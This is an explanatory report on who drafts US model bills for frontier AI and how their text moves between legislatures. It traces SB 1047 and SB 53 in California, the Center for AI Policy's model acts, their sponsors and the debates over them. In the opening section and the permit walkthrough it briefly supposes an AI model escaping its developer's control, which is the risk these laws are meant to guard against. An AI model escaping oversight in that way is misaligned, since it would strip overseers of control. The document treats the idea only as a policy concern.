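# Model frontier AI bills: who drafts them and how their text moves between legislatures

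## What a model bill is and who has written them for frontier AI

A model bill is a complete draft law that people outside a legislature write for legislators to introduce, in whole or in part. Since 2023, a handful of American advocacy organizations have written or promoted such drafts for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The drafts address rare but very large harms, such as an AI system giving a terrorist expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Some were never introduced, but similar groups also sponsored California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws.

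Outsiders have been writing state law for a long time. For *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022), the political scientist Mary Kroeger reviewed California's official bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found that outsiders had sponsored 40% of the bills introduced and more than 60% of those that became law. Sponsored bills still did better when she compared them with similar bills that had no sponsor. In *Ghostwriting Legislation*, Kroeger (2026) argues that democracy may suffer if elected officials must rely heavily on outsiders to get a well-made bill. In KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself* (2015), the former state senator Joe Simitian saw nothing intrinsically wrong with the practice, provided the legislator asks whose interest the bill serves. By then, term limits had reduced the expertise in California's legislature, and writing a law about how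 much computation goes into training a model takes a good deal of expertise.

### How an outside draft becomes a bill

California's procedure deserves the most attention because SB 1047 was the first US bill, state or federal, to deal specifically with extreme risks from frontier models. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines the author as the member who introduces a measure and the sponsor as whoever develops it and campaigns for its passage, which can be a private person or group. A sponsor may bring a one-page idea or a fully drafted bill. A guide in California Globe lists drafting the bill language among a sponsor's usual jobs, along with the fact sheet and meetings with committee staff.

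California Legislative Counsel's *A Guide for Accessing California Legislative Information on the Internet* explains that a legislator who agrees to carry the bill sends the proposal to the Office of Legislative Counsel, the legislature's own lawyers, who put it into bill form and return it for introduction. Micheli (2023) notes in *What Lobbyists Should Know about Drafting Bills and Amendments* that the legislature will not process a bill or amendment until it is "in Legislative Counsel form". The drafter checks that cross-references work, that the new sections fit the existing codes and that the people bound by the law could understand it. In a busy week, the drafter may have to do all this in less than a day, according to Capitol Weekly's *Legislative counsel a tale of the bill drafter*.

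Sometimes the state's lawyers draft a bill before any legislator has signed on as its author. KQED's *Details fuzzy on legislative lawyers drafting bills for influential groups* cites insiders who say that lobbyists get the lawyers' help with these "unbacked" bills through someone in the legislature, then shop them around until a member agrees to introduce them.

After a bill is introduced, it normally waits 30 days and then goes to a policy committee, followed by a fiscal committee if it would cost money. Committee staff write an analysis of what the bill would change and who supports it. Members amend it, often several times, and the other house repeats the process. The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law unsigned, or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

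Committee documents record some of this extensive rewriting. In a footnote to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), staff explained that the words "in 2024" had been left in the bill's central definition by mistake after an earlier round of amendments, and that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had agreed to remove them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists thirteen changes that narrowed that bill to meet opposition, including the removal of a requirement for independent audits. Many people besides those who wrote the first draft had worked on SB 53 by the time Newsom signed it.

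Some procedural terms recur in the history of these bills. An intent bill states that the legislature means to act on a subject and leaves the rules for later. California's official glossary has no entry for the term. Its closest entry is for "spot bill", a bill that makes a trivial change to an existing section of law so that its author has something to amend after the deadline for new bills. A discussion draft, used mostly in Congress, is text that a member circulates for comment before introducing it.

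A chapter amendment is New York's way of changing a bill that has already passed. The governor and the legislature agree on the changes, the governor signs the original bill, and a second law makes the changes. So the law that companies must follow may differ a good deal from the text that legislators first voted for.

Preemption means a higher level of government displaces the laws of a lower one on the same matter. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. California's SB 53 preempts on a smaller scale, displacing regulation of frontier models by the state's cities and counties.

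The word "sponsor" means different things in different legislatures. *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (Micheli, 2024) explains that in Congress it means the legislator whose name is on the bill. New Yorkers use it in much the same way. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) calls Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act because they are the legislators who carried it. Californians would call them authors and reserve "sponsor" for an organization such as Encode.

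### The organizations

The Center for AI Policy, founded in Washington in 2023, is the clearest case of a group that set out to write law. At its launch, it said it would turn policy ideas into legislative text straight away, unlike organizations that develop ideas and build up influence for later. Its first money came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, and it also received seed funding through an organization sponsored by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. It kept its individual donors' names private and took no money from companies that design or build AI. It ran out of money and stopped most of its work in June 2025, two months after publishing its second model act. It estimated that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month.

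The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047, is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that has wide freedom to lobby but whose donors get no tax deduction. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit tax filings, lists it as formed in July 2023, with two employees and $718,870 in revenue that year.

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in July 2020, while she was in high school. Under its earlier name, Encode Justice, it co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, as did Economic Security California Action. Each bill had three sponsors, and Secure AI Project, the third sponsor of SB 53, had not sponsored SB 1047.

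Staff have also moved between these groups. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, used to work at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Nathan Calvin*. His move is one plausible way that experience with the vetoed bill reached its successor, though it does not show who drafted any particular clause.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group led by former congressman Brad Carson, focuses on Congress. Committee staff did not name it as a sponsor of either California bill.

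### Evidence of who wrote what

The best evidence of who wrote a model bill is a dated draft that an organization has published in full on its website under its own name. The Center for AI Policy published its model acts of 2024 and 2025 this way. A published draft does not show whether a legislator used it, however. In *Model Legislation*, the group invited congressional offices to take all or part of its 2025 text and said it did not mind who got the credit, so a later bill's failure to mention the group is not evidence against borrowing. Only comparing the bill's wording with the draft's would help establish whether a legislator borrowed from it.

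The next kind of evidence is a sponsor's name in an official committee analysis. It is good evidence that an organization promoted the bill and worked with its author, but weak evidence about who drafted it, because sponsors do such different amounts of work. When KQED asked legislative staff in 2015 what a sponsor does, one aide said that sponsors bring the idea and help write the language, while another said only that they "share similar priorities" with the lawmaker. SB 1047 had three co-sponsors, and the label doesn't show which of them, if any, wrote the bill's definition of a covered model.

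The label also misses a lot because, KQED found, neither house required anyone to disclose a sponsor or what the sponsor had done, even if the sponsor had written the whole bill. Legislators could choose whether to name the sponsor on a background form. Two people who attended a meeting in Senator Jerry Hill's office told KQED that airlines had drafted language for a tax bill. Hill said he did not believe in sponsored bills, and the resulting bill listed no sponsor.

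An earlier newspaper investigation counted sponsors on 39% of bills in the 2007–08 session, while KQED found them on 716 of 4,800, or 15%, in 2013–14. A legislative chief of staff said the Capitol had learned to stop naming sponsors after the bad press, though outside groups may instead have lost interest in writing bills. These findings are more than ten years old, and practice may have changed since. The frontier AI groups look fairly open by this standard, since committee staff named them in both analyses.

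Press reports and participants' own accounts are usually the weakest grade of evidence. Encode says that it "helped pass" Illinois's SB 315 and counts New York's RAISE Act among its wins. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Revanur in May 2026, credits Encode's strategy with SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard calls Calvin a central figure behind SB 53. These claims may well be true, but they concern influence, which a group can have without drafting any text. Advocates who need donors also have a reason to claim victories. This ranking has exceptions. KQED's two witnesses revealed more about the airline bill than the official record did, and a participant's account of which clause he wrote, and when, is stronger evidence than a name on a list of sponsors.

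Comparing even a reliable draft with a bill requires distinguishing text reuse from concept reuse. Text reuse means that wording moves from one bill into another, while concept reuse means that a rule or institution moves but the wording is new. For example, an invented model bill might say, "A developer shall record each emergency shutdown in a public log within six hours." A later bill that repeats the sentence but says "large developer" reuses the text. If it instead says "Companies must publish notice of any forced deactivation by the end of the day", its drafters may have reused the concept or thought of it independently. Shared wording is far better evidence of copying, though both bills may have copied from something older.

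### Frontier models, FLOP and safety frameworks

Most of the bills identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. SB 53 defines a "foundation model" as a model that developers train on broad data, design for general output and can adapt to many tasks. Such a model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

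This is a total number of operations, though the abbreviation can be mistaken for a speed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, spells FLOPs out as "floating-point operations per second", which is wrong for these thresholds. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 used both measures. It covered models above 10^26 operations in total, and it put separate duties on the operators of computing clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster of the minimum size would reach the model threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run below their maximum, so they would take longer.

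Computation is a proxy for danger. Phillips-Robins and Singer report the main complaint about it, that a fixed threshold may come to cover routine models while missing smaller ones that reach worrying capabilities more efficiently. Some bills set thresholds in money, either instead of computation or alongside it. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", defined as one that has trained or begun training a frontier model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

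Most of these bills mainly require developers to write and publish a safety framework, which is their plan for assessing and reducing severe risks. SB 53 calls it a "frontier AI framework", while other bills call it a "safety and security protocol". Leading companies were publishing such documents voluntarily, as "preparedness" or "responsible scaling" policies, before any state required them.

Two bills that both require a safety framework may have taken the idea from company practice rather than from each other. According to CSIS, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 inspired the high computation thresholds in the state bills, so a shared threshold of 10^26 operations doesn't show that one legislature copied another.

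### The bills and their status

| Bill | Legislature | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy's first legislative proposal | Congress | Announced with the group's launch, 2023 | Center for AI Policy |
| Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 | Congress | Model bill, published 2024 | Center for AI Policy |
| SB 1047 | California | Introduced February 2024; vetoed September 2024 | Phillips-Robins and Singer; CSIS |
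| Responsible AI Act of 2025 | Congress | Model bill, published April 2025 | Center for AI Policy |
| RAISE Act | New York | Passed June 2025; signed December 2025 | CSIS |
| HB 4668 | Michigan | Introduced June 2025; still pending June 2026 | Phillips-Robins and Singer; CSIS |
| SB 53 | California | Frontier model provisions added July 2025; signed September 2025 | Phillips-Robins and Singer; CSIS |
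| Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act | Congress | Under discussion July 2025 | Phillips-Robins and Singer |
| S. 2630 | Massachusetts | Pending June 2026 | CSIS |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Signed 2026 | Encode |

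## The Center for AI Policy's model acts of 2024 and 2025

On April 9, 2024, the Center for AI Policy announced the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill for Congress. The bill would have required developers of the most capable AI systems to get federal permission before training them and again before releasing them. According to the center's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it also provided for a new federal agency, monitoring of AI hardware, civil and criminal liability, emergency powers and protection for whistleblowers. In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section, quoting some clauses and summarizing others.

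The bill had been online for about a month by then. In *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a page dated March 11, the Center for AI Policy wrote that its bill corresponded to "Line of Effort 4" (in government planning, a set of tasks that serve one goal) in an action plan by Gladstone AI, a firm that had consulted more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI labs for a 284-page report. The Center said it was proud to be working alongside Gladstone, though it did not agree with every suggestion in the plan. It did not explain whether either group had used the other's wording, so the link is evidence of a shared aim but not of who wrote any particular clause.

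### Four levels of concern

The 2024 Act sorted AI systems by how dangerous they might be. As Mowshowitz describes it, a system was initially "low-concern" if its final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP, and its developer had no duties. A system above that threshold was "medium-concern" unless it met the test for a higher tier. A "high-concern" system had at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or was at or very near the frontier of AI development. Developers of high-concern systems needed permits, although a grandfather clause covered existing systems.

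The threshold of 10^24 is a hundredth of the 10^26 that California later used in SB 53, and Mowshowitz thought it too low. But crossing it only required a developer to register and run monthly tests, so it would have burdened companies less than such a low threshold suggests.

The Act would have given the new agency 12 months to define the top tier, "extremely high-concern" systems, and 30 months to issue rules for deploying them. The agency would have had to consider whether a developer had mathematical proof that its system was robustly aligned, meaning it would reliably behave as intended, and whether the system was inherently unable to copy itself or help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz expected practically no system in this tier to pass, and he read the section as a ban starting at a capability level to be set later.

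### One developer's route through the permits

Suppose a company called Larkspur plans to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^24 operations. The model is medium-concern, provided it is well short of the frontier. Larkspur registers its plan with the agency, giving the model's purpose, where it will be trained and the maximum computation it will use. It then tests the model every month. In the fourth month the model scores 82% on a benchmark listed in the Act, above the limit of 80%. The model is now high-concern, and Larkspur must stop training and report the result.

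Larkspur now needs a hardware permit, which covers only the cluster of computers in the application. The agency scores the company on how well it would check its customers' identities, protect the cluster from hackers and prevent theft.

The application for a training permit is harder. Larkspur must state the greatest capabilities it intends the model to have and explain why they are safe. It gets credit for a theory that predicts how those capabilities will develop, and for a plan to deal with surprises, including by halting the training if necessary. The agency also asks how Larkspur would keep the model from escaping during training.

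The agency randomly picks a panel of three human judges, whom the Act calls "AI Judges", to review each application with help from private technical evaluators. The panel has 60 days and can ask for revisions or attach conditions, such as an outside audit, a limit on computation or compulsory insurance. If it rejects Larkspur's application, Larkspur can appeal to a permanent board, which may consider the whole case afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought it was backwards to give applicants several chances. Criminal courts do this for defendants because convicting an innocent person is the worst mistake, but here, he argued, the worst mistake would be to approve a dangerous model.

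Suppose Larkspur gets its permit and finishes training. It needs another permit to possess the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy. Finally, it needs a permit to deploy the finished version to a specific set of users. The agency looks for evidence that the model stays aligned under plausible conditions, and for plans to trace its use, shut it down and keep it out of countries without adequate AI safety laws. If Larkspur later wants a feature it left out of its training application, it has to apply again. If it seeks the four permits one after another and each panel takes its full 60 days, the reviews alone would last 240 days.

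Under the Act, Larkspur could not know in advance what score it needed. The agency would write the criteria later, and it could consider the applicant's reputation as well as its plans. Mowshowitz accepted that some discretion was necessary, since a company could comply with any fixed list of rules and still behave recklessly. But he worried that officials could use that discretion to favor insiders or punish a developer they disliked.

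Developers who publish their weights would have found the Act particularly hard to satisfy, because they cannot trace everyone who downloads a model or shut down the copies. Mowshowitz counted eight considerations for deployment and concluded that an open model would fail five. The Act told officials to weigh the benefits of open development and to make no automatic decisions, but he could not see how a high-concern open model would be approved.

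### The agency and its powers

The president would have appointed the head of the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, subject to Senate confirmation. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. To compete for technical staff, the agency could pay 150% of normal base salary for many posts.

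The model act gave the agency unusually broad power to make rules. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can reject a federal agency's rule, and the agency cannot then issue another that is substantially the same. The model act would have counted a new rule as different if it changed one important threshold or consequence by at least 20%. So if Congress rejected a rule for models above 10^25 operations, the agency could reissue it for models above 1.2 × 10^25. Mowshowitz supported much of the model act but wanted this clause removed. Another clause made it hard for courts to set aside rules that tightened a definition or a scoring criterion, but gave no such protection to rules that loosened one.

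Anyone training a model after a rejection, or knowingly breaking the conditions of a permit, would have faced 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would have been only a misdemeanor, with a term of six months to a year. Larkspur's managers would therefore have risked less prison time by going ahead without applying than by going ahead after a rejection, and Mowshowitz disliked that incentive.

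The Act's civil provisions combined a duty of care with strict liability, so a victim did not have to prove that the developer was careless. They had an exception for genuine error and allowed punitive damages. Liability was joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the parties responsible. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen the misalignment.

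The president could have declared an AI emergency for up to a year, and a longer one would have needed approval from Congress. During an emergency, the government could have suspended permits, seized model weights, restricted access to hardware or imposed a general moratorium.

One clause that Mowshowitz quotes refers to the emergency powers in "Section 11", but his summary puts those powers in section 16 and appeals in section 11. The reference looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.

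### Reception

The Act had no congressional sponsors when the Center announced it, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in the LessWrong post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Libertarian critics attacked it immediately. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career.

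Mowshowitz thought the draft was serious and careful but asked for too much too soon and left too many decisions to the agency. He also showed it, without giving his own view, to an acquaintance who worked on political causes unrelated to AI. That person found it professionally drafted and called it "a very good v1", but considered a new agency a serious mistake because an existing one could start work and enforce the rules more easily. Mowshowitz skipped what he took for boilerplate and at first relied on Google's Gemini model for the rulemaking sections, going back to them only when Chilson posted the text and objected to it.

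Chilson set out his criticism at length in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. The article also attacked SB 1047, which had by then passed the California Senate, while the federal bill still had no sponsor. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, replied in a letter to the editor that the article was deeply misleading.

Chilson and Green-Lowe disagreed most sharply about emergency powers. Chilson wrote that the agency's administrator could shut down the entire frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe answered that the powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval. Both figures could be correct if an order could last six months but needed the president's consent after two. In that case, Chilson was right about the maximum but wrong that the administrator could reach it alone. This is a guess, because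 neither man quoted the clause and Mowshowitz's summary covers only the president's powers.

Chilson also complained that the agency would govern systems as harmless as weather forecasting, and Green-Lowe replied that the Act explicitly exempted them. Mowshowitz instead lists weather forecasting, along with self-driving cars, fraud detection and search engines, among the uses that qualified for a "fast-track" application of less than two pages, which is a small burden but not an exemption.

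Green-Lowe was less convincing on open-source software. Chilson had written that open projects would need to verify and track every user's identity. Green-Lowe called this false, but his evidence was that such projects would pay no application fees and that regulators had to treat them fairly, which doesn't address tracking. Chilson also overreached when he wrote that the Act tried to exempt the administrator from the Congressional Review Act. The clause that Mowshowitz quotes only let urgent rules take effect without the usual delay, and Congress could still reject them.

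### The Responsible AI Act of 2025

The Center published a new version on April 29, 2025, by then under a Republican White House and Congress. Green-Lowe wrote the following month that the revision was meant to be "more Republican-friendly" and to rely more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy.

The Center for AI Policy's model act (2025) exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training and those who made narrow systems with limited applications. Other developers would hire independent auditors to confirm that their systems had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audit and could demand further safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. The Center mentioned only deployment permits when describing the Act, which suggests that it had dropped the separate permits for hardware, training and weights.

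Larkspur would probably not have needed an audit or a permit in 2025, because a model of its size would be very unlikely to cost $1 billion to train. A company that spent that much could train its model without the government's consent but would need that consent to release it.

The rules on chips became much lighter too. Reason had reported that the 2024 Act would make it a crime to buy, sell or give away a single covered chip without the right form. Green-Lowe described the 2025 version as requiring reports only from wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter. Private lawsuits became harder to bring, since only groups of people with at least $1 billion in tangible damages could sue, although the federal government could also sue on the public's behalf. The 2025 version kept joint and several liability. It also kept the emergency powers but added compensation for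 innocent parties.

The Center kept its most important demand despite these concessions. Private auditors would do most of the examining, but they could not approve a model's release, and a federal office could block any model whose audit it found inadequate. Green-Lowe argued that this would also strengthen the auditors. Companies that hired outside evaluators voluntarily could give them an early version of a model and too little time, and evaluators without legal standing had little power to object.

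He also wanted the government to know who held advanced chips, so that it could halt AI development quickly if it ever decided to. The Center did not call for such a halt. Green-Lowe wrote that when its staff raised the idea with congressional aides, they got blank stares and the meeting soon ended, but when they proposed mandatory audits, they were invited back. He considered the Center's policies about as strong as Congress would listen to. Yet the Center also described the 2025 Act as roughly the minimum that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival, and it would be a coincidence if that minimum matched the limit of what Congress would consider.

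### Traces in Congress and the end of the Center

There is no good evidence that a clause from either act reached an introduced bill. Three web searches for the 2024 Act's own terms found no such bill, but this was a shallow check. It did not compare the Act with the text of any bill and would miss a reworded clause.

The best sign of the Center's influence is Green-Lowe's statement that three congressional offices accepted its edits to their AI bills, none of which passed. He wrote that the edits included increasing a safety office's powers and protecting its officials' financial independence. He declined to name the offices, saying this would breach Washington etiquette, so nobody can check his account against a text. The account is plausible, but he gave it while appealing for donations. Even if it is accurate, the Center may have written the edits for each bill rather than taken them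 from its model acts.

Green-Lowe distinguished the model act from the closest bill then before Congress, which Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King had developed by December 2024. He wrote that the bill dealt with the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction and made no provision for systems misaligned with human values. The bill's text also includes a concern that new requirements could keep new companies out of the industry.

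A later federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, did include independent audits. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes an annual audit of a developer's compliance, whereas the Center wanted an audit before each system's release. Nothing connects the bill to the Center, and several other groups had proposed audits by then.

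The Center had little time to promote its second act. In May 2025 Green-Lowe reported that it had about $150,000 in cash and was spending $133,000 a month, nearly all of it on a staff of ten. In 2024 donors had written six-figure checks after half-hour calls, but funding then fell by more than half. He named eight funders who had turned the Center down and said none had offered a specific criticism of its work. Some told him other projects looked more promising, or that politics no longer seemed an effective way to promote AI safety. He blamed a decline in the Center's reputation, which he considered undeserved.

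The Center's closure in June ended its plans to take the 2025 Act to the relevant committees and to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington in the fall. By Green-Lowe's count, its staff had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years.

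## California's SB 1047, the vetoed bill of 2024

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco began with SB 294, an intent bill that could not pass. He introduced it in September 2023, too late in the year for the usual process, because he wanted comments on it. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from his office, quotes him as saying that the best way to get feedback on an idea was "to put legislative text in print".

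Senator Scott Wiener tested an outline of SB 1047 in an earlier bill, SB 294. Companies training the most advanced models would tell the state which dangers they were testing for and how they would respond to warning signs. A reviewing body would assess these plans and audit the companies. Developers who failed to take proper precautions would face strong liability, and cloud companies would have to know who their largest customers were. The state would also create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies.

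All of this returned in SB 1047 five months later. But Wiener's office had not mentioned a shutdown capability or a certification before training when it announced SB 294, and these became two of the most disputed parts of SB 1047. Wiener probably learned little from SB 294 about how people would react to them.

### Who drafted it

When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, his office named the same three sponsors as the committee analyses (*Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*). Neither his office nor the committees said who wrote the bill's text.

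Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an article hostile to the bill, claims that the Center for AI Safety and its director, Dan Hendrycks, drafted the bill "in all but name". It quotes Nathan Calvin, the Center's policy counsel, as saying that the Center set up its Action Fund after policymakers, including Wiener, asked for more direct help with policy. Calvin's statement is good evidence that Wiener sought the Center's help, but it doesn't show who wrote which parts of the bill.

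Supporters' accounts are no more specific. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Calvin on its podcast, credits him with helping shape the bill. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* describes a deal that combined two groups' wish lists. One list concerned AI safety. The other seems to have been the public computing plan, which Economic Security California, one of the sponsors, praised most when Wiener introduced the bill. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, had also advised on SB 294. According to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, Wiener said the bill drew heavily on President Biden's executive order.

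The Center for AI Safety very probably had a large part in drafting SB 1047. This evidence does not establish whether Hendrycks or someone else wrote the first draft.

### What the bill first required

The Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed the bill as it stood on March 20, 2024, after at least one round of amendments. Its most unusual requirement was that a developer decide, before training a model with more than 10^26 operations or one of similar ability, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a "hazardous capability", such as being able to help someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for changes that others might make to the model after training.

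A developer that could make this determination would have certified it under penalty of perjury and been exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that made an honest mistake could have stayed within the law by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until the developer complied.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it first had to:

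- protect the model from theft and misuse
- be able to carry out a "full shutdown"
- follow all relevant guidance from government, industry and standards bodies
- write and follow a safety and security protocol, with audits "as appropriate"

After training, the developer would test the model and could try again to make the determination. If it still could not, it could release the model with safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It would then have to certify its compliance every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

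A new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology would have reviewed the certifications, issued guidance and accredited auditors. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down in an emergency. Developers and cluster operators would also have had to publish their prices and treat customers equally.

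If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could seek damages or the shutdown or deletion of the model. Penalties could reach 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and 30% for later violations. The bill would also have created CalCompute and protected employees who reported violations.

### How the bill changed

In April Wiener replaced the "positive safety determination" with a "limited duty exemption", as the marked-up text in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows. The test stayed the same at first, but by June its wording was slightly softer, and a developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not have a hazardous capability.

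Opponents called the early test a catch-22, because a developer had to train a model to learn what it could do but could not train it without first making the determination. The Senate committee's staff answered, correctly on the bill's wording, that a developer only had to decide whether it could make the determination. They expected that most developers could not, and would go ahead with training under the safeguards.

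The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was more sympathetic. In its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), staff quoted the California Chamber of Commerce's version of the complaint and said it explained why developers were in an impossible position. They added a better argument, that it made little sense to exempt some very large models if the bill assumed such models were inherently risky. The committee removed the exemption in June, so the business lobby's objection helped produce a bill that put the full duties on every developer of a covered model.

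The same committee closed a loophole that would have let a developer avoid most duties by copying its model onto other machines and calling the copy a "derivative". It also made audits compulsory, so that from 2028 developers would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, had urged something similar in the spring, arguing that companies should not be "grading their own homework".

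The bill changed substantially again in August, and Wiener said the amendments addressed many of the AI industry's concerns. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reported that they replaced the criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one and removed the proposed regulator. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 and the Senate agreed the next day. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the enrolled version, the final text sent to the governor, to September 3.

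The table compares the March version with the final text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Part of the bill | March 2024 | Enrolled bill | Who sought or made the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determination before training | Developers who could make it escaped most duties | Removed; all developers of covered models had the duties | Chamber of Commerce objected; Assembly committee removed it |
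| Full shutdown | Included copies and derivative models | Only training, models and derivatives under the developer's control | Chamber of Commerce and open-source developers objected; Assembly committee narrowed it |
| Compliance reports | Certified under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior officer; civil penalties | AI industry, according to Brice |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency wrote rules; a nine-member board approved them | Assembly committee added the board; industry opposed the division |
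| Audits | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026, but not a condition of release | Future of Life Institute urged stronger audits; Assembly committee made them compulsory |
| Outside guidance | Developers had to follow all of it | Developers had to consider it | Industry coalition called the duty unworkable |
| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of development cost excluding labor | 10%, then 30%, of computing cost | Unclear |
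| Price rules | Public prices and equal treatment | Removed | Unclear |
| CalCompute | Department of Technology, with consultants | 14-member consortium, preferably within the University of California | Assembly committee sought the university link |

The enrolled bill limited penalties for cluster operators and auditors to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones. Brice gave these figures as the bill's penalties, but a developer that spent $100 million on computing could have owed up to $10 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and $30 million for a later one.

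In *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, the host of The Cognitive Revolution considered the amended bill less ambitious but probably better. As amended, it would mainly have required frontier companies to write and publish safety plans.

### The case against the bill

Many critics thought the bill was too cautious about dangers that nobody had yet seen. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, called them "the stuff of science fiction" in Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). He argued that developers could hardly guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that nobody would misuse a general-purpose tool. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* made a similar objection.

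The June and August amendments addressed much of this objection. The final bill required developers to take reasonable care, which Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* described as the default standard in common law. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that companies were wrong to assume the law exempted them from liability when a computer caused the harm. This weakens the claim that the bill invented liability for software, although the bill did add penalties and give the attorney general new powers.

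Open-source developers had a stronger case, since they cannot switch off other people's copies of their models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that few people would build on a model that its original developer might shut down, and that university research would suffer most. The Assembly committee's staff replied that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch", and their amendments made this clear. Yet AEI's *California's SB 1047 moves closer to changing the AI landscape* listed a kill switch among the requirements that had not substantially changed by the end. This was misleading, because the shutdown requirement no longer applied to copies outside the developer's control.

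Even after the shutdown duty was narrowed, developers still had to take reasonable care that modified versions of their models did not pose unreasonable risks, including versions modified by others. In June, the Assembly staff doubted that anyone could guarantee this. They cited leaked figures, which they warned might be unreliable, suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text). OpenAI said that a model's behavior could begin to change after further training on roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of that amount. The original developer would have stayed responsible until someone retrained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed to create a covered model.

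The August amendments may have reduced this burden by accident. Under the enrolled bill, a retrained copy counted as a derivative only if the retraining cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy retrained for $50,000, even though a stranger is more likely to remove a model's safeguards through inexpensive retraining. The drafters probably meant to use the $10 million figure only to decide when responsibility passed to whoever did the retraining.

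Wiener's office answered complaints about startups by pointing out that the bill created no obligations for them. The duties applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, or to covered models retrained at a cost of more than $10 million. This was a good answer to the worry that small companies would have to write safety protocols, but it did not address Li's concern that large developers would stop releasing models that startups and universities could use.

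The coalition letter also argued that the threshold was unfair to the first company to build a capable model, because computing gets cheaper and a rival could train an equally capable model a few months later for less than $100 million and escape the law. The final bill did not fix this. The agency could change the threshold for computing power, but only the legislature could change the dollar amount.

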